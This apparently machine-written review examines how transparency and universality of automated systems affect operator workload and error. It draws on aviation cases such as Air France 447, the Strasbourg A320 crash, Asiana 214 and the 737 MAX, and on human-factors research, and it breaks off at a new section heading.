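# Transparency and Universality in Automated Decision Systems: Effects on Operator Workload and Error

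## What operators do after automation, and the two properties that shape their work

An automated decision system selects or carries out a decision that a person would otherwise make. Examples include an airliner's autopilot and software that calculates benefit claims. A pilot, controller, plant operator or caseworker still supervises the system, acts on its output or takes over the cases it leaves. Human factors, the field that studies people working with machines, calls this person the operator. Two properties of the system's design strongly affect how demanding the operator's work is and which errors occur in it. Transparency is the degree to which an operator can see the system's current state, the reasons for its decisions and its next action. Universality is the degree to which the system handles all the cases it meets equally well, including uncommon ones.

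Both mattered in the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-safety agency BEA, describes the sequence. At 2 h 10 min 05 the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. One of the two copilots took the controls and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft was climbing and had lost about 50 knots. It then stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea at 2 h 14 min 28, killing everyone aboard, four minutes and 23 seconds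 after the handover, the moment at which control passed from system to person.

The flight-control computers changed their behaviour because they had detected a sudden drop in measured speed. The crew could see that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that some protections were lost, but no message identified the failed speed measurement as the cause. The messages that did appear replaced one another quickly, and reading them distracted the crew from flying. The BEA also lists the copilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes, so the missing message is one part of the explanation.

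### The two jobs that remain

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the copilots' position 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation leaves an operator two jobs, which are to monitor whether the system is working correctly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not. Nobody designed these jobs around what people do well. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to remove the operator, but still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

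Operators who take over from automation need skills they haven't been using while it ran the process. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without practice, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Knowledge of the process fades too, and new operators who have only ever monitored may never acquire it. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must take over at once has no time for this. Because people usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need to be more skilled and less loaded than average at that point.

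Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's deeper objection is that if a computer decides faster than a person, and on more factors, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also conceal a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

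Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016 and argued that the problems were still unresolved. Strauch also points to an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. But Bainbridge herself reported work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results with a single control loop, while an autopilot gave better results in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. So taking a person out of direct control is not always a loss, and the effect seems to depend on how much else the person has to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system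 performance* (2014) calls turning active controllers into passive monitors a problematic choice, especially where society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

### Transparency and universality

Operators may need several kinds of information about a system. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 human-factors papers and found that transparency may concern a system's capabilities, responsibilities, activities or goals. A system can be transparent about some of these but not others. The copilots of flight 447 could see the autopilot's state (it had stopped) but not the reason for it.

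Research uses several narrower terms in place of "universality", which is not an established technical term. Coverage is the share of cases a system decides itself, and competent coverage is the share it decides correctly. Residual cases are those it leaves to a person. The competence boundary separates the cases a system can decide correctly from those it cannot, whether or not anyone can see where that boundary lies. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, specified by engineers, under which a system should work. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance on cases the designers did not anticipate.

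None of these quite captures evenness. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets all 900 routine ones right but only half of the 100 unusual ones. Its accuracy is 95%. A second system that gets 95% right in both groups is equally accurate but far more universal. The difference matters to the operator because all 50 of the first system's errors are among the unusual claims, and an operator who knows this can check those claims.

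A system can have either property without the other. Driverless cars come closest to having both. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes send staff a request to confirm the choice. The other examples in the table are ordinary cruise control and two functions of the A330 that crashed in 2009.

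| | Broad: copes with most of the cases it meets | Narrow: copes with few, or fails on an important kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Waymo's cars cross dark junctions by rule and signal to staff when they are unsure | Conventional cruise control shows the speed it will hold and does nothing about traffic ahead |
| **Opaque** | The A330's autopilot flew the cruise until the speed readings disagreed, then disconnected without a stated cause | The A330's stall warning fell silent when measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, with no sign that it had stopped judging |

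The placings are relative. Waymo's staff can tell from a confirmation request that a car is unsure, but not why. Even a system in the best cell still needs human work. Waymo's staff received so many requests at once that they fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

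The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall, because below 60 knots the computers treated the readings it depends on as invalid. When the copilot at the controls rightly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he then raised the nose again and the warning stopped.

Changes to the A330 also show that a remedy can improve one property without affecting the other. Before the accident, airlines and authorities had dealt with earlier icing events mainly by technical means, such as replacing certain probes. Better probes make disconnections rarer and so extend the conditions in which the autopilot can cope, but they do not help a crew when a disconnection still occurs. With a message naming the speed failure, the crew would know why the autopilot had disconnected, although it would disconnect just as often.

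The two properties are independent, but designers may still have to make trade-offs to provide both. Bainbridge pointed out that if an operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where a faster method exists.

### Four stages of automation

Some of the automation on flight 447 kept running, so "automated" is too coarse a word for what happened. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level, from none to full. For example, a dashboard gathers and presents figures, a decision aid also recommends an action but leaves the choice to the person, and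 an autopilot chooses an action and carries it out.

A handover can be complete at one stage of a task and very incomplete at another. On the A330, the disconnection returned choosing and acting to the copilots, while the machine kept gathering and analyzing information. It had compared the speed readings and rejected them, but the cockpit displays never showed that result in usable form.

According to Vu and colleagues, studies usually find that higher levels of automation lower the workload people report, but risk leaving them less aware of the situation and more likely to miss system failures. Where that risk is serious, it makes sense to automate the early stages more heavily than the late ones. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo proposed this for soldiers who supervise several uncrewed vehicles. They recommended a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and deciding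 separately how far to automate decision-making. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the scheme transfers to real control rooms. They agree with Kaber that models built on the stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and they want research to move out of constrained, artificial settings. The stages are still useful for describing what a system does, but they are less reliable for predicting how an operator will fare.

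### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity, so the same task can impose a heavy workload on a novice and very little on an expert. Most studies measure it by asking operators, and the standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how Hart and Staveland built it from 16 experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and the operator's rating of their own performance, from good to poor.

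In the full version the person also compares the scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributes more to workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight $w_i$. With ratings $r_i$ from 0 to 100, *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* gives the two scores in use as

$$\text{weighted} = \frac{\sum w_i r_i}{15}, \qquad \text{unweighted} = \frac{\sum r_i}{6}.$$

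If someone rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted score is 64 and the unweighted score is about 48. Which version is better remains open. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies. In the 29 that compared the versions, the unweighted one was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. A later online experiment, *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), favours the full version because it yields more insight without burdening participants unreasonably.

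The larger weakness is that a score has no fixed meaning. People rate a task against whatever they have just been doing, and Hart thought researchers were still a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. The review *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports an average score of 25.3 for the easy condition and 62.8 for the hard one across 19 articles that used a laboratory set of flight-like tasks. But averages in individual articles ranged from 10 to 56 for easy tasks and from 45 to 77 for hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either. Ratings are much more useful for comparing two designs within one experiment than for showing that a job is safe. A single rating at the end of a shift also combines hours of quiet with a few minutes of emergency.

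A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The experimenter gives the operator a second, less important task, and poor performance on it suggests that the main task leaves little spare capacity. But the second task also adds to the operator's workload. *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance* reports an experiment that used a secondary task for this purpose. Participants ran a simulated railway for ten minutes and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, then ran it for ten more minutes while completing a paper task and rated their workload again. People also differ in which task they neglect when they can't keep up with both. The method is also unsuitable for real emergencies, when a crew should not be given extra work.

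Physiological measures record activity in the heart, skin, muscles or brain, and can track a task second by second without questioning the operator. They show that the body is responding but not why, and fear or physical exertion can change some of the same signals as thought. They are also often validated against the questionnaire they might replace, and a signal validated this way can't resolve doubts about the questionnaire's ratings. In the studies that *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* reviews, the NASA-TLX was often the comparison, and 12 of them used its overall score.

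Workload is distinct from quality of work. Hart notes that people may perform well under unacceptable strain, and that a watch-keeping task that appears undemanding can receive very high workload ratings because it is boring. A design that leaves operators with only watching to do may therefore save less effort than it seems to.

### Situation awareness and the kinds of error

The copilots mainly lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They did perceive the problem, and one said "we've lost the speeds" eleven seconds after the disconnection. But they did not understand it. The crew never connected the lost speeds with the procedure for them and never identified the stall, so they could not foresee where the aircraft was going. Researchers are right to measure situation awareness separately from workload, since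 Hart found studies in which the two rose together, studies in which one fell as the other rose, and studies in which they were unrelated. A display that makes work feel lighter does not necessarily make the operator more aware of the situation.

Operators can err by relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on a system when it is wrong, which Parasuraman and Riley link to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting a navigation system that had lost its satellite signal, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting a system when it is right. Pilots on other flights had tended to dismiss the A330's stall warning as spurious because, according to the BEA, moderate turbulence in cruise can set it off briefly when the aircraft is in no real danger. Both errors come partly from experience, because operators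 learn how much to trust a system from the cases it usually handles and then trust it just as much in unusual ones.

Errors can also be divided by what the operator does. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. An error of commission is a wrong action taken because the system's output indicated it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output or its silence instead of checking other evidence, can produce either. A mode error, by contrast, is an action that would be correct in another state of the system.

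Which of these errors is more likely depends largely on what a system does at its competence boundary, and the A330's functions behaved differently there. The autopilot disconnected, which suddenly increased the crew's workload and left them to diagnose the problem. The stall warning went silent, which can lead to errors of omission. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and then reappeared without anyone switching it back on. The BEA thought that the bars seemed more credible because they had reappeared, and that they could have influenced how the flying copilot reacted to the stall warning, which would have been an error of commission.

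## Hidden modes and automation surprises in the cockpit

The flight director on flight 447 disappeared and came back although nobody had touched it. Cockpit automation often changes state like this, and the same knob or button can then have a different effect. A mode is a system state that determines how the system treats a given input or situation, and a pilot who mistakes one mode for another can make a mode error. An automation surprise is a wider category that covers any action, or failure to act, by the system that the operator did not expect. Some surprises involve no pilot error, and a pilot can also make a mode error without being surprised, because nothing looks wrong until it is too late.

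### How a mode error arises

The sequence begins when the system changes mode. The pilot may command the change by pressing a button, or the system may make it alone because the aircraft has reached a stored altitude or is about to leave its safe speed range. A change can also come through a linked function, when adjusting one setting switches the mode of something else. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected 28 pilot reports of uncommanded mode changes on the Boeing 737-300. Most often, the autopilot had been holding a vertical speed the pilot had chosen, and it switched to another mode when that rate pushed the airspeed out of range. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

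The display then fails to make the mode change obvious. The new mode usually appears as a short label on one of several displays, each covering a different part of the automation. The pilot has to look at the right label at the right moment and work out what it implies for the rest of the automation. Feedback from the aircraft is also slow. In older systems a wrong input soon had a visible effect, but a modern system can follow a wrong instruction for a long time before anything looks odd.

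A pilot who has lost track of the autopilot's mode acts as if the old mode were still active, or does nothing because the old mode required nothing. Sarter and Woods argue that automation added the second possibility. Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which waited for the user to type, so an error required the user to do something. An autopilot carries out long sequences by itself, so the pilot can also err by failing to intervene.

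One of the 737 crews in their collection had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet but levelled off at 29,000 on a controller's instruction. Nobody changed the cruise altitude stored in the flight computer. When the aircraft reached the displayed descent point, it stayed level, even though all the relevant automation was engaged. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to its upper limit.

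### Testing a design for hidden states

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann turned this problem into a test that an analyst can run before an aircraft flies. The test starts from two descriptions of the same system, a machine model and a user model. The machine model contains every state the system can be in and the events that move it between states. The user model contains only the states and transitions that a pilot can learn from the display and training material, so it is usually much smaller. The analyst also sorts the states into classes based on which differences matter for the pilot's task. For example, two states in which engine thrust holds the airspeed might share a class, while a state with the engines at idle would belong to another.

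The analyst then runs the two models side by side. If the machine is in state $m$ and the user model is in state $u$, an event $e$ moves the pair as follows:

$$(m, u) \;\rightarrow\; (\delta_M(m,e),\; \delta_U(u,e))$$

Here $\delta_M$ and $\delta_U$ are the transition rules of the two models. The analyst starts from a pair of states that agree, follows every possible sequence of events, and looks for pairs in which the two states belong to different classes, $c(m) \neq c(u)$. When the states differ in this way, a pilot who has read the display correctly and remembered the training still has a false belief about the aircraft. The analyst also looks for transitions that exist in only one model, which would leave the pilot waiting for a change that does not happen or facing one that the training did not cover.

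Sarter and Woods think the pilot of the Indian Airlines A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 entered a mode called open descent without realising it. The table shows the test applied to their account, with the states simplified.

| Event | Machine model | User model without the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Descending to the set altitude; thrust holds the speed | The same |
| Aircraft comes within 200 feet of the set altitude | Altitude acquisition; thrust holds the speed | No change |
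| Pilot sets a lower altitude | Open descent; engines go to idle | Descent to the new altitude; thrust holds the speed |

The models begin to differ in the second row, but the difference is harmless because thrust still holds the speed in both. It becomes dangerous one event later. In open descent, the autopilot holds the speed by pitching the nose down and ignores altitude limits the crew programmed earlier. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. A designer who found this mismatch in advance could remove the transition or make altitude acquisition noticeable enough that the pilot's model would include it.

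The test's main weakness is that it only proves things about models. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain that formal proof is attractive because it covers every situation in the model, whereas a simulation covers only the scenarios someone chose to run. But they also think that people are considerably harder to model than machines. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe the proof as applying to "an appropriately scaled model" of the system, and the scaling may remove the state that causes trouble. The user model also represents what a pilot could know, so a display can pass the test because it contains the right label, even if busy pilots tend not to read it.

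### "33" at Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg at night flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. To control a descent with the autopilot, the pilot could set either a flight path angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both settings used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

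The captain had briefed an approach at 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet horizontally each minute, so the intended rate of descent was

$$14{,}700 \times \tan 3.3^\circ \approx 850 \text{ feet per minute.}$$

The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, almost four times the intended rate. It left 5,000 feet and struck the mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later. At the intended rate, it would have descended only about 640 feet in that time.

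The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) states that it could not identify any scenario with certainty, though many retellings suggest more confidence. The investigators considered two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the crew believed the autopilot was in the angle mode, because they had forgotten to switch modes or had instead pressed a neighbouring button that changes the altitude display between metres and feet. In the second, the captain knew the autopilot was in the vertical speed mode but dialled "33" mechanically, because it was the number he had briefed. The FAA's account calls the mode mistake "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

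Only the first explanation is a mode error in the strict sense, but both rely on a display window that made two very different commands look nearly identical. The criticism of the display therefore doesn't depend on which explanation is true.

A third explanation was a fault in the control panel, which the Commission considered improbable but could not rule out. Its figures from reported incidents suggested that pilots confused the modes, and failed to notice for some time, about once in every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so one would expect roughly 14 such errors. Over the same period, the investigators knew of only one panel that had corrupted a pilot's setting, on three flights eight months after the accident. These rough figures support the human explanations over a panel fault.

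Poor transparency explains only part of the accident. The active mode was labelled near the digits, and the captain's main flight display also showed the mode and the selected value. A special condition for the A320's certification had required Airbus to indicate the active mode by something other than the position of a button. In *Direct Causes of the Accident*, a chapter of its report, the Commission of Investigation gives the display as one of several reasons why the crew did not notice the descent. The display suited normal situations but gave too little warning when someone had made an error. The two pilots also communicated very little and omitted many required callouts and height checks, and Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system.

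The authorities tried two remedies. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* records that by 20 February 1992 the French regulator had warned airlines about the two modes and asked them to check their procedures. The display later changed too, and now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300". The warning works only if the pilot remembers it under pressure. The extra zeros appear every time, though the pilot still has to look at them.

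### How often automation surprises pilots

Accidents don't show how common these problems are in ordinary flying. The first large-scale evidence came from *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. A "glass cockpit" has computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and error. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% that it still had modes and features they did not understand.

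Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to pilots of the 737-300. They surveyed 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Of those, 67% said the automation still surprised them and 45% said there were parts of the flight management system they did not understand. Previous experience with glass cockpits seemed to help, as 42% of the 19 pilots who had flown one before reported surprises, compared with 72% of those new to them. The percentages could be well off for the airline as a whole, because few pilots replied and those who had been surprised had more reason to. The descriptions the pilots supplied are more useful, and many concern the calculation of the descent path. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did.

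Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator to find out what they knew. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training on that aircraft. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco that included events the earlier reports suggested would cause trouble. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions in quiet periods.

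Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route, but more had trouble with unusual ones. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle on this aircraft pushes the levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Three of them recognised the omission when prompted, which suggests that they had the knowledge but couldn't apply it to the situation. Of the four who did disconnect the throttle, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

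Similarly, only three pilots knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, and seven knew none. When the researchers cut off the signal for vertical guidance, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display from which the indications had vanished. Experience greatly reduced one kind of slip. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode that would use a new target they had entered, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so.

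This is stronger evidence than the surveys because the researchers observed gaps in knowledge instead of asking pilots to rate themselves. However, some answers were about hypothetical events, and a pilot might omit a step in conversation but still perform it in the aircraft. The study also had no comparison group flying a more transparent design, so it shows where pilots lost track of the automation but not how much of this a better display would have prevented.

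The best estimate of how often automation surprises occur in routine service comes from a questionnaire that 200 Dutch airline pilots completed. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. The pilots typically flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. De Boer and Hurts also found that the surprises rarely had serious consequences. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) analyses the same questionnaire and reports that 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and only one led to damage.

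De Boer and Dekker asked whether automation surprises come from misplaced trust or from a poor understanding of the system, and they favoured the second explanation. Most pilots (59%) said their latest surprise had not changed their trust in the automation. Pilots noticed the surprise themselves in 89% of cases, while alerting systems revealed it in 7% and colleagues in 5%. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases, which the researchers read as a sign of poor understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable.

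Parts of this argument are weak. Pilots can only report surprises that somebody discovered, so the 89% is weak evidence about mode errors that pilots never notice. Reading "malfunction" as "misunderstanding" is also an inference that the researchers did not check against the aircraft's records. And the paper lists excessive trust as a cause in 38 cases, or 12% of the 315 reasons pilots gave. Those cases make up 21% of the 180 surprises, close to the 19% the paper gives for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems. Both explanations probably hold for some surprises.

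An FAA-sponsored working group reached a similar view from much broader evidence in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). The group examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, more than 700 incident reports and observers' records from over 9,000 airline flights. It found that pilots often successfully manage risks that no procedure foresaw, so counting only errors would give too negative a picture. But pilots were still getting confused about autopilot modes and making mistakes in programming the flight computer two decades after Sarter and Woods's studies. De Boer and Dekker quote the group's judgement that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training".

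### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too slowly and struck the seawall before the runway, killing three of the 307 people aboard. According to the 2014 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft had been too high, and the captain flying it selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. The altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet, in case the landing had to be abandoned, and the aircraft was already below that. The autopilot therefore began a climb and the engines accelerated. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

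With that combination of settings, the automatic throttle went into hold mode and stopped controlling the speed. Normally it would have added thrust as the aircraft slowed, and the captain expected it to. The airspeed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103 before the crew tried to climb away. These events include every step of a mode error. A linked function changed the throttle's mode, the only direct notice was the word "HOLD" on the display, and the pilot continued as if the throttle were still controlling the speed.

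The NTSB nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to the crew's performance. Its probable cause includes their mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. It lists the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as a contributing factor that made mode error more likely. It also lists fatigue and poor supervision by the instructor as contributing factors.

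This division seems fair. The hidden mode explains why the aircraft had no protection against low speed, but not why the crew failed to notice the falling speed on the displays in front of both pilots, or why they continued an approach that was already unstable.

### The 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX was much harder to see. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could not select it, and no label showed when it was active, although they could see and hear the trim wheels turning beside them. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and training.

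On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose up, but MCAS kept pushing it back down until the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its 2019 report that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for the crew to respond properly. In the terms of Degani and Heymann's test, the machine model had a state with no counterpart in the user model.

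But the committee also found failures of other kinds. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one fault was enough to trigger it, and it could act again each time the pilot corrected it. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and maintenance staff did not detect the error after installing it. The aircraft had behaved the same way on the previous day's flight. That crew regained control by switching off the electric trim but did not report the problem fully.

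After the Lion Air accident, Boeing told airlines how to respond to such a failure, and the name MCAS became widely known. In the second accident, on 10 March 2019, a sensor fault set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew used the switches that cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the electric trim, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people aboard died. Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS and the faulty sensor reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the final report gave too little attention to how the crew managed thrust and speed. On either view, knowing about MCAS was not enough to make it safe. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act, and the manuals and training now describe it.

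### Why surprises raise workload at the worst moment

A surprise can raise workload because the pilot has to find out what the automation is doing while still flying the aircraft and talking to the controller. On Lion Air 610, the faulty sensor also produced a stall warning, a shaking control column and differences between the two pilots' speed and altitude displays. Each had its own procedure, and none pointed directly to MCAS.

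Startle and surprise can also harm a pilot's performance in many ways, as Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) warn in *Startle Effect Management*. One explanation, given in *Dealing with unexpected events on the flight deck*, is that people understand a situation through a mental frame and have to replace it when events no longer fit, which is harder under acute stress. The paper recommends practice with varied and unpredictable scenarios, because a pilot who rehearses an expected failure does not practise being surprised.

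Surprises also tend to come when the crew are already busy. During the final approach, the automation may change mode several times in quick succession while controllers give new instructions and the crew prepare to land. Reading the mode labels and monitoring the flight path both rely on vision. Under multiple resource theory, which Wang and Pinto describe as the prevailing account of workload, tasks that draw on the same resource interfere with each other. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that automation had reduced physical work but required more planning and monitoring, and that pilots spent less time looking outside near airports.

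At Strasbourg, the crew was overloaded before the error occurred. They had switched late from the approach they had planned, and the controller's guidance then left them to line up with the runway, configure the aircraft and start the descent almost at once. The Commission concluded that they concentrated on the horizontal path and left the vertical path entirely to the automation. Workload can therefore cause a mode error as well as result from one, and a crew on a short approach may not have time to break this cycle.

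Experienced pilots adapt to this. When the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had to join a new course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced ones used a quick setting on the panel. Five of the six trainees typed a new point into the flight computer, which took more inputs and kept their eyes inside the cockpit.

Pilots regard a sudden handover as difficult. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) describes a European survey of 151 people in which 72% agreed that it is hard to regain control when the automation reaches its limits before disconnecting, and 68% thought the tasks that follow could be beyond a pilot's capabilities. These are opinions from a small sample. Nobody measured the workload of the crews in the accidents described here, so the claim that surprise overloaded them is an inference from what they had to do and what they missed.

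### What certification requires

Accidents such as Strasbourg led the FAA and other authorities to study how crews interact with automated cockpits, and the FAA published the results in 1996. The main regulatory response was paragraph 25.1302, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added to CS-25, its certification standard for large aeroplanes, in 2007. The FAA adopted a counterpart with the same number in 2013. Both rules require cockpit equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way where its behaviour matters to the crew's work. The design must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task and, as far as practicable, help them manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

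This goes further than the special condition for the A320. A label naming the active mode would satisfy a rule about indicating modes, but a regulator can now ask whether pilots will be able to predict what the aircraft does next. A manufacturer can answer with a description of the design, an analysis, a comparison with an earlier aircraft, or trials with pilots in a simulator or in flight.

The rule sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum share of pilots who may misread a mode. It also assumes a qualified crew trained on the equipment, so "predictable" means predictable to someone with up-to-date knowledge. Sarter and Woods's pilots were also qualified and trained, yet most would have left the automatic throttle connected. Applicants do not have to use formal analysis of the kind Degani and Heymann proposed, so they need not search every combination of modes. Trials with pilots cover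 a limited number of scenarios, and real surprise is difficult to produce because participants know they are taking part in an evaluation.

The 737 MAX shows how much the choice of test scenario matters. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore faced the tail movement without the accompanying alarms, and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly crews would react did not account for the combined effect of those alarms. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts and indications that a failure would produce.

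Certifiers may be troubled by a system's behaviour but have no grounds to refuse it, as the background to the Asiana 214 accident shows. The aircraft was a Boeing 777, whose automatic throttle logic was similar to the 787's. Before the accident, EASA's specialists examined the 787's logic and regarded the exceptions to its automatic speed protection as inconsistent from a pilot's point of view. They recommended that Boeing improve them, but accepted that the certification requirements did not oblige Boeing to provide the protection at all.

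## Do displays that explain the system reduce workload and error?

Displays can show operators more of what an automated system is doing and why, to help them predict it better. This could reduce their workload, because they no longer have to infer the system's reasons from its behaviour, or increase it, because they have more to read. Most experiments on such displays date from 2014 or later, and many simulate military tasks such as supervising uncrewed vehicles.

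### Three levels of explanation

Experimenters most often design these displays using the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model has three levels, which match the three parts of situation awareness. A Level 1 display shows the system's goals, current state and proposed action. Level 2 adds the system's reasons, and Level 3 adds the outcomes the system projects, often with an indication of how uncertain they are.

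*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, eight of which used this model. Two of the experiments shared a simulator and showed each level with simple symbols. A battery icon showed the state of an automated agent (Level 1), and a clock showed that its priority was saving time (Level 2). A red box beside the clock meant that the agent predicted a loss of time (Level 3).

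The model has two weaknesses as a basis for experiments. Each level includes those below it, so a Level 3 display differs from a Level 1 display in several ways, and comparing the two can't show which addition mattered. Experimenters also disagree about what belongs at each level. Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss an earlier review, which found that experiments using the same model in similar settings had produced inconsistent results.

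### Telling better judgement from more agreement

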